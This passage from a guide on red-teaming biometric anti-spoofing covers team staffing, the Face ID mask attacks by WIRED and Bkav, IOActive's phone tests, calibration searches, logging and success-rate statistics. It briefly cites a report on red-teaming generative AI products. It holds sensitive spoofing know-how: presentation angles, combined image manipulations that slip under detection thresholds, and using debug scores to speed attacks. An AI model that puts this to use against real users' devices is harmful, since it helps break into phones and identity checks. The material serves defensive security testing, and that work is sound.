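Machine-learning engineers can look for gaps in the training data and run stored images through passive PAD in bulk, but they shouldn't dominate the team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that simple attacks on Microsoft's AI products often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks also typically need full access to the model, which most attackers don't have. The success rates come from generative AI and may not carry over to biometrics, but the limit on access applies there too.

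Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend attacking the whole product, not only the AI model. In one AI video-processing service, they found an outdated component outside the model that let an attacker upload a malicious file and reach internal systems.

According to Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), if a face narrowly fails to match Face ID's stored data and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and temporarily adds it to that data. This helps an owner who has changed their facial hair or make-up, but a security tester would also ask whether somebody who knows the passcode could use it to make the phone accept a different face.

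Security testers may also try attacks that a mask-maker is unlikely to think of because they need no copy of the face. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes one that used the owner's own face.

The results also depend on whom the team impersonates. A single volunteer accounted for every failure in one of the Red Bleed tests. Relatives are also worth recruiting, even though they would attack without a fake. Fortune (2017) reported that a male family member unlocked a woman's iPhone X with his own face, although their ages were far apart and his face was smaller.

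### Staff, laboratories and outside researchers

Internal staff have the best access. They can read PAD scores, ask for special builds and start before the product is finished, and the company doesn't have to share its secrets with outsiders. They are also easy to call back after a fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that fixes can introduce new problems, so they favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single test.

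Employees on a red team may hesitate to report a flaw that would delay a launch their manager has promised. Microsoft reduces this conflict by making its AI red team responsible only for identifying risks and giving product teams the resources to fix them. A biometric developer can do the same, and can also have the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

Accredited laboratories are more independent. Under the FIDO Alliance (2019) rules for its biometric laboratories, a vendor can't own a laboratory without the Alliance's agreement, and a laboratory can't evaluate a product it helped design, though it may help the vendor debug the product before the official test. Laboratories applying for accreditation must disclose what share of their revenue comes from each of their ten largest vendor customers. Any company hiring a laboratory could reasonably ask the same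 question, because a laboratory that earns half its income from one vendor has a financial reason to avoid upsetting it.

The rules also protect confidential material. Only authorised people may enter the test areas, and releasing the vendor's data requires its written approval. But the laboratory must keep its samples, reports and logs for three years after it submits its evaluation, so volunteers need to know this before they agree to take part.

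Accreditation doesn't guarantee that a laboratory has the skills a particular red team needs. FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* warns that Common Criteria accreditation alone does not demonstrate biometric competence, and requires biometric testers to attend training and pass an exam. STQC, an Indian government testing body, tells biometric device laboratories to check their staff's competence routinely. BixeLab, itself an accredited laboratory, calls accreditation just a baseline, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*. A company that wants realistic masks should ask who will make them and look at that person's earlier work.

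Outside researchers can supply the rarest skills, and they have less reason than employees to please the company. Ahmad and colleagues say that using them reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, but also warn that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A PAD researcher, for example, could easily have ties to a competitor. Every outsider who learns a working attack could also leak it, so each should get only the access their part of the test requires.

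Cost depends on the type of work. Internal staff already draw salaries, but a company that tests one product a year may not have enough work for a sculptor. A laboratory already has equipment, procedures and experience with volunteers, but its client pays for the formal process as well as the testing. Ahmad and colleagues say external red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and suggest that an internal team can help by identifying useful areas to examine first.

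For most companies, it makes sense to start with internal staff and bring in outsiders after fixing the obvious weaknesses. A company doesn't need to pay a professional mask-maker to find out that PAD accepts a printed photograph. If the company needs a certificate, the laboratory can test the finished product separately.

### Face ID and the mask-makers

At the iPhone X launch in September 2017, Apple senior vice president Phil Schiller said the company's engineers had worked with professional mask-makers and make-up artists in Hollywood to protect Face ID against masks. Bkav (2017), a Vietnamese security company, quotes Schiller as saying that the engineers had used these masks to train the neural network.

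WIRED's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) pointed out that Schiller never said all the masks had failed. Apple says in its security paper that it trained a separate neural network to resist photographs and masks, but gives no success rate for either. The paper's one-in-a-million figure is for a random person's face.

Because the network had trained on these masks, good results against them would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Apple may also have tested it on masks from other makers, but neither Schiller's remarks nor the security paper includes such a result.

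WIRED began planning its own attempt to fool Face ID almost immediately after the launch. It recruited Marc Rogers, a security researcher who in 2013 had been among the first people to break Apple's fingerprint reader, and Margaret Caragan, who had made masks and prosthetics for film and television for more than a decade. Caragan took a cast of WIRED writer David Pierce's face and made masks of it in five materials. The project cost thousands of dollars, and Face ID rejected every mask.

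The team couldn't tell how close it had come to fooling Face ID, because Face ID gives no score. With internal access, Rogers and Caragan might have learnt which mask came closest and whether PAD or the matcher had stopped it. Their failure is good evidence that Face ID was hard to fool, even for a skilled mask-maker and an experienced attacker with several weeks to try. It doesn't establish that masks never work, or even that all of Caragan's masks would have kept failing with more tries.

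Bkav received an iPhone X on 5 November. Five days later, about a week after the phone went on sale, it published a video of a mask that cost about $150 unlocking one. But the video didn't show the enrolment, and SiliconANGLE (2017) reported suspicions that the researchers might have enrolled the mask itself.

Bkav then gave the news agency Reuters several demonstrations, and the mask appeared to work each time. But Bkav declined to enrol a face and test the mask from scratch. According to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), which carried the Reuters story, Bkav said the phone and mask had to be positioned at very specific angles and that refining the mask could take up to nine hours. A full record of the enrolment and every attempt, kept by a test operator, would have resolved much of the doubt.

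The phone may also have gradually adapted to the mask, because Face ID can save a new capture when a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode. Bkav said it had strictly avoided entering the passcode while making the mask. It also argued that a phone that had adapted to the mask would have accepted it from other angles, which this one did not. Bkav was less clear about how its researchers got through numerous failed attempts, since Face ID requires a passcode after five. The owner may have unlocked the phone with their own face between attempts.

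On 27 November, Bkav announced a second mask, costing about $200, and released another video. Bkav said that the mask unlocked the phone immediately after the owner enrolled, which left no opportunity for learning. This evidence supports the claim that a mask could unlock an iPhone X, because one success is enough to show that an attack is possible. It doesn't establish a success rate, because Bkav didn't report how many tries, phones or faces it tested.

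Bkav also didn't demonstrate the attack on an unwilling stranger. It said that hidden cameras could capture enough of a person's face in a few seconds, but it would have had to test that separately. Bkav manufactured smartphones, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault with Apple's. That doesn't make its evidence false, but a company should ask about such interests before giving an outside researcher early access.

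Bkav succeeded where WIRED had failed, even though WIRED had an experienced mask-maker and apparently spent more, so craft skill alone doesn't explain the difference. Bkav's theory was that Apple had trained its network on real faces and Hollywood masks, so a face that partly resembled each could confuse it. Bkav couldn't inspect the network to confirm this, but a machine-learning engineer inside Apple could have checked it against the training data and PAD scores.

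Rogers said that if the mask attack was real, the biggest surprise was that Face ID didn't require the eyes to move (NPR, 2017). A security tester with access to the attention check could have investigated that separately, without first making a mask good enough to pass the matcher.

### The Orb and the audit that didn't cover spoofing

The Orb is a device that scans irises for World, a digital identity project formerly known as Worldcoin. The scan is meant to ensure that each person registers only once. The project has given cryptocurrency to people who register, which gives them a reason to register more than once. An attacker only needs to look different from everybody who has already registered, so a team that specialises in copying particular people would be poorly suited to testing the Orb.

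The Orb checks for fakes with infrared, depth and thermal sensors, so its red team needs people who understand all three and people who can make convincing fake eyes. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a copy of the project's white paper, says that an internal red team was testing various attacks and that outside collaborators would join soon, partly through a bug bounty. It doesn't describe the internal team's skills or results. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists internal testing, audits and a bug bounty among the ways the developers improve the Orb, so at least part of the plan seems to have gone ahead.

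The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the Orb's software separately in August 2023. Three consultants spent a total of six engineer-weeks on it, with full access to the source code and two test devices. In *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*, Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap (2024) report 12 findings. The only high-severity one concerned a library that reads QR codes. None gave an attacker a direct way to defeat the security goals the consultants set out to test. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists seven of the 12 as fully resolved, three as partly resolved and two as unresolved.

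The consultants examined how the Orb handled personal data, whether a malicious QR code could compromise it and whether its updates were secure. Spoofing was not among those goals, hardware was out of scope, and there wasn't time to test the neural-network libraries or the thermal camera's software thoroughly. The review therefore provides useful evidence about data handling but none about whether someone could use a fake eye to obtain a second account. Someone who reads that the Orb has had an independent security audit could easily assume it covered both.

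Publishing the code hasn't made PAD open to outside inspection either. When Worldcoin released the Orb's main software, it removed some code relating to fraud checks, according to the news site Blockworks. This makes both planning attacks and doing independent research harder. A reasonable compromise would be to show the missing code to a few trusted researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

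### When to enlarge the team

A team needs a new member when its scope includes an attack that nobody on it can carry out well. It may also need one when outsiders keep finding weaknesses it missed. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a paper on software security, defines the escape rate as the share of vulnerabilities first discovered in production. If a red team finds 15 weaknesses before release and outsiders find five afterwards, the escape rate is five in 20, or 25%. If four of those five required knowledge of optics, the team should probably recruit an optical engineer. A low escape rate is reassuring only if capable outsiders have been looking for weaknesses.

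Two teams can test the same version separately before release and compare their results. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method for software, in which one team finds vulnerabilities, the developers leave them unfixed, and a second team sees whether it finds them again. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals in a second catch.

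Suppose, again in an invented example, that team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. Team B found half of team A's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, its 10 imply a total of 20. The Chapman estimate is a version of this calculation that corrects for small numbers:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, and m is the number both teams found. The result is (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or about 19, which suggests that about three weaknesses remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from 14 to 25, although the total can't be below the 16 already known.

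If two of the six weaknesses counted as shared are actually different flaws, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises to about 28, so the teams should agree beforehand on what counts as one weakness. They also shouldn't discuss their findings until both have finished.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the teams' discoveries are independent. Suppose that both teams consist of mask-makers and the product has 35 weaknesses. A mask-maker could find 20 of them, but finding the other 15 requires an optical engineer. If team A finds 12 of the 20 and team B finds 10, they should have about 12 × 10/20 = 6 in common by chance. The estimate is still about 19, which is roughly right for the weaknesses that mask-makers can find but omits the 15 that they can't.

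Even among the weaknesses that both teams could find, some are easier than others. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

This is why adding someone with a new skill can uncover more weaknesses than adding people with the same skills. In the example, only four of the 20 weaknesses that mask-makers can find remain unknown. A third team of mask-makers that could find half of the 20 would probably add about two. An optical engineer who found only a third of the 15 weaknesses that mask-makers can't find would add five.

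Teams with very different skills can produce the opposite error. If mask-makers find 12 weaknesses and software testers find 10, with only one in common, the estimated total is about 70, but the overlap may be small only because the teams looked in different places. The calculation is most useful for deciding whether to hire another team with the same skills. If only about three weaknesses of that kind seem to remain, a different specialist is probably a better choice.

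Another way to check a team's skills is to plant weaknesses and count how many it finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* also describes this method for software. A biometric developer could give the team a test version with one of the infrared checks switched off. If the team doesn't notice, it may need someone who understands the sensor better.

Neither method can show that a team has found every vulnerability. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, and recommends fixing flaws quickly and designing resilient systems over trying to find them all. The argument is about information systems in general, but tens of thousands of fake fingerprints are possible, so a fixed total of vulnerabilities seems doubtful for biometrics too.

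No published study appears to have measured the effect of enlarging a biometric red team, for example by giving the same product to teams of different sizes or by comparing teams with and without an optical engineer. The case for adding new skills first therefore rests on reasoning about overlap and on individual examples such as the near-infrared screen. A company that tests several products could collect better evidence by recording who found each weakness, how long it took and which skills it required.

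Sometimes it's better to hire another engineer than another tester. If the developers have fixed only four of the 16 known weaknesses, an engineer to work on the remaining 12 would probably protect users more than a tester who could find a seventeenth.

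## Searching for the attack that works best

A red team has to find the strongest version of each attack before measuring how often it works. Suppose a tester can hold a printed photograph at 49 positions in front of a phone. At one position the phone unlocks on 60% of tries, and at the other 48 it never unlocks. If the tester makes the same number of tries at every position, the overall success rate will be about 1.2%. But an attacker who has practised on the same model of phone will go straight to the position that works and get in on most tries.

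Counting the tries that led to a discovery causes the opposite error. Suppose instead that the photograph works on 10% of tries at every position, and the tester makes five tries at each. By luck alone, there is a 98% chance that at least one position will produce two or more successes, an apparent rate of 40% or higher. A tester who reports that rate overstates the weakness at least fourfold. To avoid both errors, the team should finish the search, choose one instrument and keep its settings constant, and then count only new tries.

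The ISO/IEC (2020) standard for security evaluations of PAD also separates counting from searching. Evaluators first measure error rates in a functional test. They then search for attacks without using statistics, and must create fakes outside the standard set. They can count first because one repeatable success fails the product, whatever its exact rate. A red team usually has to tell the developers how often an attack works, so it needs a count after the search.

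ISO/IEC's PAD testing standard describes a sequence of this kind. Evaluators first try a range of instruments, then run much more extensive tests on each one that fooled PAD and calculate its APCER. The strictest version sets the APCER threshold at 0%, so an instrument that succeeds once in each phase counts as a successful attack. If an instrument stays below the threshold, the evaluators should still try to improve how they make or present it. An improved instrument is in effect a new attack, so its count should restart from zero.

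### Android's calibration phase

Android calls this search the calibration phase. Android's rationale is that testers should measure the spoof acceptance rate only at the system's weakest point. For face unlock, testers vary the instrument, the presentation format and whose face the instrument copies.

The instruments are printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. The tester calibrates each type separately, because the best conditions for one may not suit another. Presentation format covers anything else about the fake or its surroundings that might help the attack succeed, such as the curvature of a print, the lighting or whether the phone is upright or on its side. The tester also tries faces of different genders, ages and ethnicities, because machine-learning systems often perform substantially worse for some groups.

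The search for the best position then goes as follows:

1. The tester deletes every face stored on the phone and enrols the target in bright light, 20 to 80 cm from the phone.
2. The tester places the fake straight in front of the phone, within the same range of distances. The phone should see the fake clearly but not the stand that holds it.
3. Keeping the distance constant, the tester raises the fake by 10 degrees and tries to unlock the phone. The tester continues in 10-degree steps until the fake leaves the camera's view, then does the same downwards.
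4. The tester moves the fake 10 degrees to one side and repeats the whole vertical series, then continues in 10-degree steps on both sides.
5. The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position for that species. If no position stands out, the tester uses the one straight in front.

Angles matter because, according to Android, face recognition is typically more permissive when the face is at an acute angle to the camera. People often hold a phone in front of them, pointed up at their face, so the system has to tolerate that angle.

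If the fake stays in view up to 30 degrees in every direction, the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Android doesn't specify how many tries to make at each. One is too few, because a fake that works one time in five still fails three times in a row about half the time. A reasonable compromise is three tries at every position, then ten more wherever the phone unlocked at least once. At Android's estimate of 30 seconds per try, the first pass takes about 75 minutes for each species and face.

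The tester then keeps the calibrated position fixed for the test phase and makes at least 10 tries on each of at least 10 enrolled faces. Android lets testers use the same face for calibration and testing. A stricter team would test on new faces, since the chosen position may suit the calibration face unusually well.

Android acknowledges that this protocol mainly covers copies of the target's face and leaves out other attacks, such as those that use LEDs or patterns meant to work like a master key. Android says that such attacks could work in principle, but that nobody has yet shown them to be effective against face systems that measure depth. It plans to revise the protocol if somebody does. The fingerprint protocol has a similar limit, because Android based it on the cost and availability of today's materials. A red team that follows either protocol exactly will therefore search thoroughly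 for the best way to present a known kind of fake, but will hardly look for new kinds.

### Checking that the instrument could have worked

A rejected fake is evidence about PAD only if the system would have accepted it without PAD. In another invented example, a team presents ten masks and the phone rejects them all. The team then switches PAD off, and the matcher accepts only two of the masks. The other eight would have failed anyway because they didn't look enough like their targets, so the team has tested PAD with only two masks.

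Android expects testers to show that their instruments pass this validity check. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to check each instrument or batch and to document how they did it. Laboratories can present the instrument to a similar biometric system that has no PAD or has it disabled, or calculate a quality score for the image it produces. A red team with inside access should ask the developers for a version of the product with PAD disabled, because another company's matcher may be more or less tolerant than the product's own.

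Concealment needs a different check. With PAD off, the system should capture a usable face from the fake but fail to match it to the wearer. If it can't capture a usable face, it may ask for another try or call a member of staff, and the concealer wants to avoid both.

An instrument can pass the validity check and still be a poor fake. Matchers accept mediocre pictures of the right person, so a print may match easily even though PAD detects it from its colour or infrared reflection. An attacker with a better print might then succeed where the team failed. When none of the standard fakes has worked, Common Criteria evaluators try higher-quality ones, which resemble the target more closely or produce captured images with higher quality scores. They can also copy a different person. In vein recognition, for instance, thicker blood vessels give a clearer pattern to copy.

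### BixeLab and attacks that only work together

Android's grid changes the position of the fake one step at a time. Testing other changes separately in the same way can miss attacks, because two manipulations that each fail alone can succeed together. Biometric Update's *‘Red Teaming’ approach to biometric spoof attack detection testing discussed by BixeLab* reports this as the main finding from Ted Dunstone and Stewart Pope of BixeLab, who presented the laboratory's red-team method, Level R, at a workshop in 2021. In their example, one manipulation changed the exposure of a picture and the other changed its shape.

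One possible explanation is that PAD often adds several cues into a single score. In a hypothetical case, PAD rejects anything that scores above 50, and a plain photograph scores 70. Each of the two manipulations lowers the score to 58 on its own, so the phone stays locked both times, and a tester who can't see the score will probably drop both. If their effects add up, using both lowers the score to 46 and the phone unlocks.

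Testing combinations takes longer but is feasible. Six manipulations give six single tests and 15 pairs. Trying every combination would take 64 tests, including one with no manipulation. Most teams will therefore probably stop at pairs, unless they can see PAD scores that point to a promising group of three.

At Level R, testers also search beyond the sensor. They add instruments from Level C and look for ways to exploit the product's workflow, variations in image quality and weaknesses in external security. Some of the work isn't biometric, such as forging the identity document that a remote customer has to show. BixeLab still calculates standard rates such as APCER, along with measures specific to the client's product.

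Pope also said that small differences in how testers make or hold a fake, such as the type of paper in a paper mask, can greatly affect whether PAD catches it. That fits what Bkav said about the precise angles its Face ID mask needed. The evidence from the workshop is limited because the account gives no product names or success rates, and BixeLab left its demonstration out of the recording for security reasons. BixeLab also sells this kind of testing. But any team can easily check the claim about combinations on its own product.

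### IOActive's tests of five phones

*Facial Recognition Research* (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022) describes a search on real products in much more detail. Gonzalez and Moles, who work for the security company IOActive, tested face unlock on five phones that relied on an ordinary selfie camera: the Samsung Galaxy S10+, OnePlus 7 Pro, Nokia 9 PureView, Xiaomi Mi 9 and Vivo V15 Pro. Five volunteers enrolled, and the researchers normally made 20 tries for each volunteer on each phone.

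The testers began with a photograph on a screen and tried a printed one where the screen failed. They photographed the volunteers under the same lighting and at about the same distance as during enrolment, then adjusted the pictures and the background. They also made 3D masks from ordinary photographs. To find out which parts of a face had to be visible for a phone to unlock, they covered parts of the real faces and the fakes. In separate tests, pairs of volunteers who looked alike tried to unlock phones enrolled with each other's faces.

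Gonzalez and Moles bypassed every phone for at least one volunteer. They calculated success rates for the photographs with Android's formula but published only three colour-coded categories. In the top category, the phone unlocked reliably before reaching its limit on failed attempts; in the middle one it unlocked occasionally, and in the bottom one it never did. "Occasionally" could mean one success in 20 or many more, so a buyer can't get a rate for any phone from the results. The researchers say they calculated the rate once they had achieved an unlock, which suggests that the search came first, but they don't say whether they excluded the search attempts.

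They also noticed possible differences between ethnic groups, but rightly warned that five people were too few to establish a link. The results do show that a search needs several faces, because a tester who recruited only one volunteer could easily have picked somebody whose photograph didn't work.

The researchers also examined the OnePlus app's code and found that the app checked for a complete, well-lit face with open eyes, calculated a liveness score, and then requested a match score. It also wrote useful information to the phone's log while evaluating a face. According to IOActive's *Biometric Hacking* (2022), the researchers had not used these logs for the published results but planned to use them next. Scores would make a search much faster, because a tester could tell that a change had helped even when the phone stayed locked. Developers should give their red team that information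 and remove it from the version they sell.

These phones are now several years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and fooled 133 of them (64%) with a printed photograph, according to its article *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The share rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell slightly in 2025. These results show that a search should begin with the simplest fakes, although they count phones rather than attempts and so don't measure how often the photograph worked on any one phone.

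### Running a session

A session should start with a hypothesis specific enough for a test to disprove. For the invented banking app, the tester could start with "PAD accepts replayed video more often when the phone is below the face" rather than "try some videos", which is too vague. The tester then knows to vary the phone's position, and knows that finding no increase in acceptance with the phone below the face would count against the hypothesis.

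The tester logs each attempt in full before making the next, because people tend to remember successes better than failures. The tester changes one thing between attempts. After testing each change on its own, the tester combines them in pairs, starting with any that moved the PAD score closer to acceptance or produced a different message from the phone.

When a fake works, the tester repeats the attempt with exactly the same settings. If it works again, a second tester tries to reproduce it using only the log. If the second tester fails, the first tester's success may have been luck, or the log may be missing something important, such as how the first tester held the mask. The two can then work together to find out which.

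A red team can borrow BIO-iTC's rule for deciding whether an attack is reproducible. The evaluator presents the fake ten times, and the product passes if the fake succeeds at most once. If it succeeds twice, the evaluator makes up to ten more tries, and a third success means the product fails. Under this rule, a product that accepts a fake on 20% of tries still has about a 41% chance of passing. A red team should therefore keep an attack on its list after one failed reproduction, especially if the attacker would get many tries.

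The team also needs to decide in advance when to stop. ISO/IEC tells evaluators to continue until they have an appropriate level of confidence, which is sensible but hard to apply. A team could agree to leave a hypothesis when a second operator has reproduced the attack, when 20 variations in a row have failed to improve on the best result, or when two days have passed, whichever comes first. These numbers are only examples, and a product that protects large bank accounts should get a longer search. Without a rule, testers tend to stop as soon as something works, even if a slightly different version would work far more often, so it's worth spending a few hours on variations of any successful attack before measuring it.

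Limits on failed attempts will interrupt the search, so the team should ask for a test version without them. Entering the passcode to continue can also change the stored face, because some systems, including Face ID, update it over time. The search could then gradually make the phone accept the fake. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to turn this adaptation off for testing once the system has learnt from genuine users. A team that can't turn it off should delete the enrolment and create a new one before it starts measuring.

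### What to write in the log

The FIDO Alliance requires a log with at least five fields for every interaction with the product: the time, the tester, the type of attempt, the expected outcome and the actual outcome. The log must also include practice attempts, threshold changes and maintenance such as cleaning the sensor. A red team's log needs more detail, because somebody else has to be able to repeat the attack. The entries below are invented.

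| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and attempt number | 14:32, attempt 87 |
| People | Operator 2 presenting, operator 1 logging |
| Type of attempt | Search |
| Product | Phone 3, app version 4.1, PAD model 17, default thresholds |
| Enrolment | Subject 6, new enrolment at 09:10 |
| Instrument | Number V-06-02, replayed video, 41st presentation |
| Settings | 30 cm away, phone 20 degrees below the face, office lighting |
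| Change since last attempt | Phone lowered by 10 degrees |
| Expected outcome | Rejection by PAD |
| Actual outcome | Rejection by PAD, score 58, message "try again" |
| Other events | Lens cleaned after attempt 85 |

Recording each attempt's type ("search", "reproduction", "measurement" or "control") keeps search results out of the final success rate. Otherwise, someone could later raise the rate by counting a lucky discovery, or lower it by counting careless early failures.

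The FIDO Alliance prefers the product to write the log automatically, with manual entries for details it can't detect, such as who was holding the fake. BIO-iTC requires a unique identifier on every instrument. It also recommends photographs or video of the important steps in making, using and storing each type. A complete log amounts to instructions for defeating the product, so the team should protect it as carefully as the masks.

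### Results that look better than they should

A fake that worked earlier may fail later because it has deteriorated. BIO-iTC warns that the damage may be invisible, and that the success rate of some fake fingerprints begins to fall within a few weeks. The real finger also changes, since skin is drier in winter than in summer, so an old copy may no longer match a new enrolment. Evaluators who reuse stored instruments therefore have to test fresh ones alongside them and discard any stored instruments that perform much worse than expected. A red team can also repeat the validity check at the end of a session. If the fake no longer passes with PAD off, the team should exclude the recent rejections from its results.

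Faulty enrolment has a similar effect, because even a perfect copy of a face can't match a bad reference. BIO-iTC requires each volunteer to complete at least five trial enrolments before testing starts, to confirm that the system can enrol and verify them.

Silent sensor failures are harder to notice, because a locked phone looks the same whether PAD caught the fake or the infrared light stopped working. In another invented example, a mask succeeds on 20 of its first 50 tries, then the sensor fails and the phone rejects the next 50. The log shows a success rate of 20%, but the rate while the sensor worked was 40%. The team can catch this by having the enrolled person unlock the phone as a control at the start of the session, after every 20 attacks and at the end. If a control fails, the team should discard the results of every attack since the last successful control and find the cause.

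Testers also need to log non-responses separately. ISO/IEC requires evaluators to define what counts as a non-response, for example no image within five seconds, and to report the rate separately for attacks and genuine users. A non-response may mean that the system ignores fakes, which a designer may want because it gives the attacker no information, or that the tester held the fake outside the camera's view. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to try at least three instruments of the same material before concluding that a product doesn't recognise that material.

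A product can look safer than it is if the red team tests it on people the developers have already worked with. Employees who gave their faces for PAD's training data may also volunteer for the red team, and PAD may have learnt to recognise fakes of those people. ISO/IEC says that security evaluators should use a test crew the developer doesn't know beforehand, and requires PAD test reports to state whether subjects were reused. The same problem can develop slowly if the red team retests every fix on the same five volunteers, since the developers will keep adjusting PAD until those five are safe. The team should keep some volunteers back for the final measurement, and the developers shouldn't receive their images until that measurement is finished.

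Even after a careful search, a finding of no successful attacks applies only to what the team tried. Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* reports the same advice from BixeLab about laboratory tests, whose results hold for the specified instruments, approach and implementation. "We found no successful attack" is therefore too broad. The invented bank's team could instead write that two operators spent three days presenting replayed video of eight people's faces to version 4.1 of the app and never got in.

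## How many attempts are enough

A red team needs very few attempts to prove that an attack is possible. ISO/IEC notes that testers don't need a very large number of presentations to establish whether a type of attack succeeds reproducibly. Under CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), a European specification for evaluating biometric products, one successful attack within the agreed attack potential rules out the "High" level of assurance.

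Estimating how often an attack works, or showing that it rarely works, takes many attempts. If a fake succeeds on 7% of tries, a tester who tries it five times has about a 70% chance of seeing only failures.

### Fifteen people and 210 instruments

The FIDO Alliance's test is a good model because its numbers are public. The Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as active. Under that version, the laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one instrument of each of its 14 chosen species for each person, or 210 instruments. It presents each instrument in ten transactions, which gives 150 per species and 2,100 in all.

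A transaction is one or more attempts that end in a decision to accept or reject, and the vendor sets the maximum number of attempts. According to Bhattacharjee (2025) in *Information About Evaluations*, a guide from an accredited Swiss laboratory, a transaction simulates an attacker who tries again immediately after a failure. If a product allows three attempts per transaction, 150 transactions include up to 450 presentations, so a rate per transaction isn't comparable with a rate per presentation.

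A 7% limit allows 10 successes in 150 attempts, because 11 would be 7.3%. The more lenient 15% limit allows 22. For remote face checks, the 7% limit applies to each species, and an additional 4% limit across all species allows 84 successes in 2,100 attempts.

At the recommended maximum of 30 seconds each, all 2,100 transactions would take 17.5 hours, whereas Bhattacharjee expects a face evaluation to last about 10 to 13 weeks. Much of the remaining time presumably goes on recruiting people, making instruments and testing the matcher's accuracy. Extra tries therefore add little time, but extra people add much more because each needs 14 new instruments.

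### Tries that get no response

Before calculating a rate, the team has to decide whether to count tries in which the system never acquired a usable sample. In an invented test, a team makes 150 tries with one species. The system accepts 10, rejects 80 and doesn't respond to the other 60. The FIDO Alliance would count the non-responses as failed attacks, giving 10/150, or 6.7%, which is within a 7% limit. Android would leave them out, giving 10/90, or 11.1%, which exceeds the limit.

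CEN also allows an evaluator to count a non-response as a failed attack once the permitted attempts have run out. ISO/IEC requires a separate non-response rate, which would be 40% in the invented test. A reader could see from that rate that the way non-responses are counted matters a great deal.

Whether to count attempts that got no response depends on why the system didn't respond. If the sensor can't detect the material, a real attacker will get no response either, so the attempts belong in the total. If the tester held the fake badly, a practised attacker would do better, and counting those attempts makes the system look safer than it is. The team often won't know the reason, so it should publish all three counts (accepted, rejected and no response) and let readers calculate the rate with or without the non-responses.

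For genuine users, by contrast, the FIDO Alliance counts a transaction as a false rejection if every attempt fails to produce a usable sample, since the owner is still locked out.

If a material gets no response from the sensor, a laboratory may record an IAPAR of 0% after trying only three instruments. Three is far too few to support that figure statistically. The justification is physical, since a sensor that can't detect a material on three people probably can't detect it on anyone. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fake that the system detects and rejects, so a red team shouldn't stop early when testing one. The laboratory must report how many instruments and transactions the 0% is based on, and a buyer should look for those numbers.

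### What 150 tries can show

Suppose a system accepts 10 of 150 tries. The observed rate is 6.7%, but the true rate, which the team would find if it could go on testing indefinitely, may be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 10 of 150 tries with one attack species succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 12%. A system that only just meets the 7% limit could therefore easily have a true rate above it. If the true rate is exactly 7%, the system has about a 52% chance of passing the test for that species.

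When no attack succeeds, the team needs an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all of 150 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 2%. If it fails in all of ten attempts, the bound is 26%, so ten failures are very weak evidence that the system resists the attack.

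A common shortcut, the Rule of 3, approximates the bound as 3/n. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) includes the rule in its guidance on measuring accuracy but does not cover security testing. The FIDO Alliance also uses the shortcut but requires only 80% confidence, which gives a bound of 1.61/n.

The FIDO Alliance requires the upper confidence bounds for FAR and FRR to be below their limits, but for IAPAR only the observed rate has to be within the limit. If the 80% rule also applied to IAPAR, a species could have at most 7 successes in 150 instead of 10, even assuming independent tries. The stated justification is that vendors aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck. That is probably true of most vendors, but a certificate alone doesn't show it. A buyer should ask for the counts, because a product with one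 success in 150 can receive the same certificate as one with ten.

The team also needs enough genuine presentations to measure BPCER. ISO/IEC says their number should exceed what the Rule of 30 requires. Under that rule, a tester who has observed at least 30 errors can be about 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one, in relative terms. If PAD wrongly stops 2% of genuine presentations, observing 30 errors takes about 1,500 presentations.

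### Ten tries on the same face

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but ten attempts with one mask of one person aren't. All ten may fail because the mask is a poor copy, or succeed because the system handles that person's face badly.

Two hypothetical products are each tested with masks of 15 people, ten tries per person, and each accepts 10 of the 150 tries. The first accepts one try for each of ten people, while the second accepts all ten tries for one person and none for the other 14. Both have an IAPAR of 6.7%, but anyone with a mask of that one person can open the second product whenever they like. The second product's result with another 15 people is also much harder to predict, because that group might include nobody whose mask is always accepted, or three such people.

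Bootstrapping takes this into account. The FIDO Alliance requires it for FAR and FRR, and a red team can use the same method for attacks:

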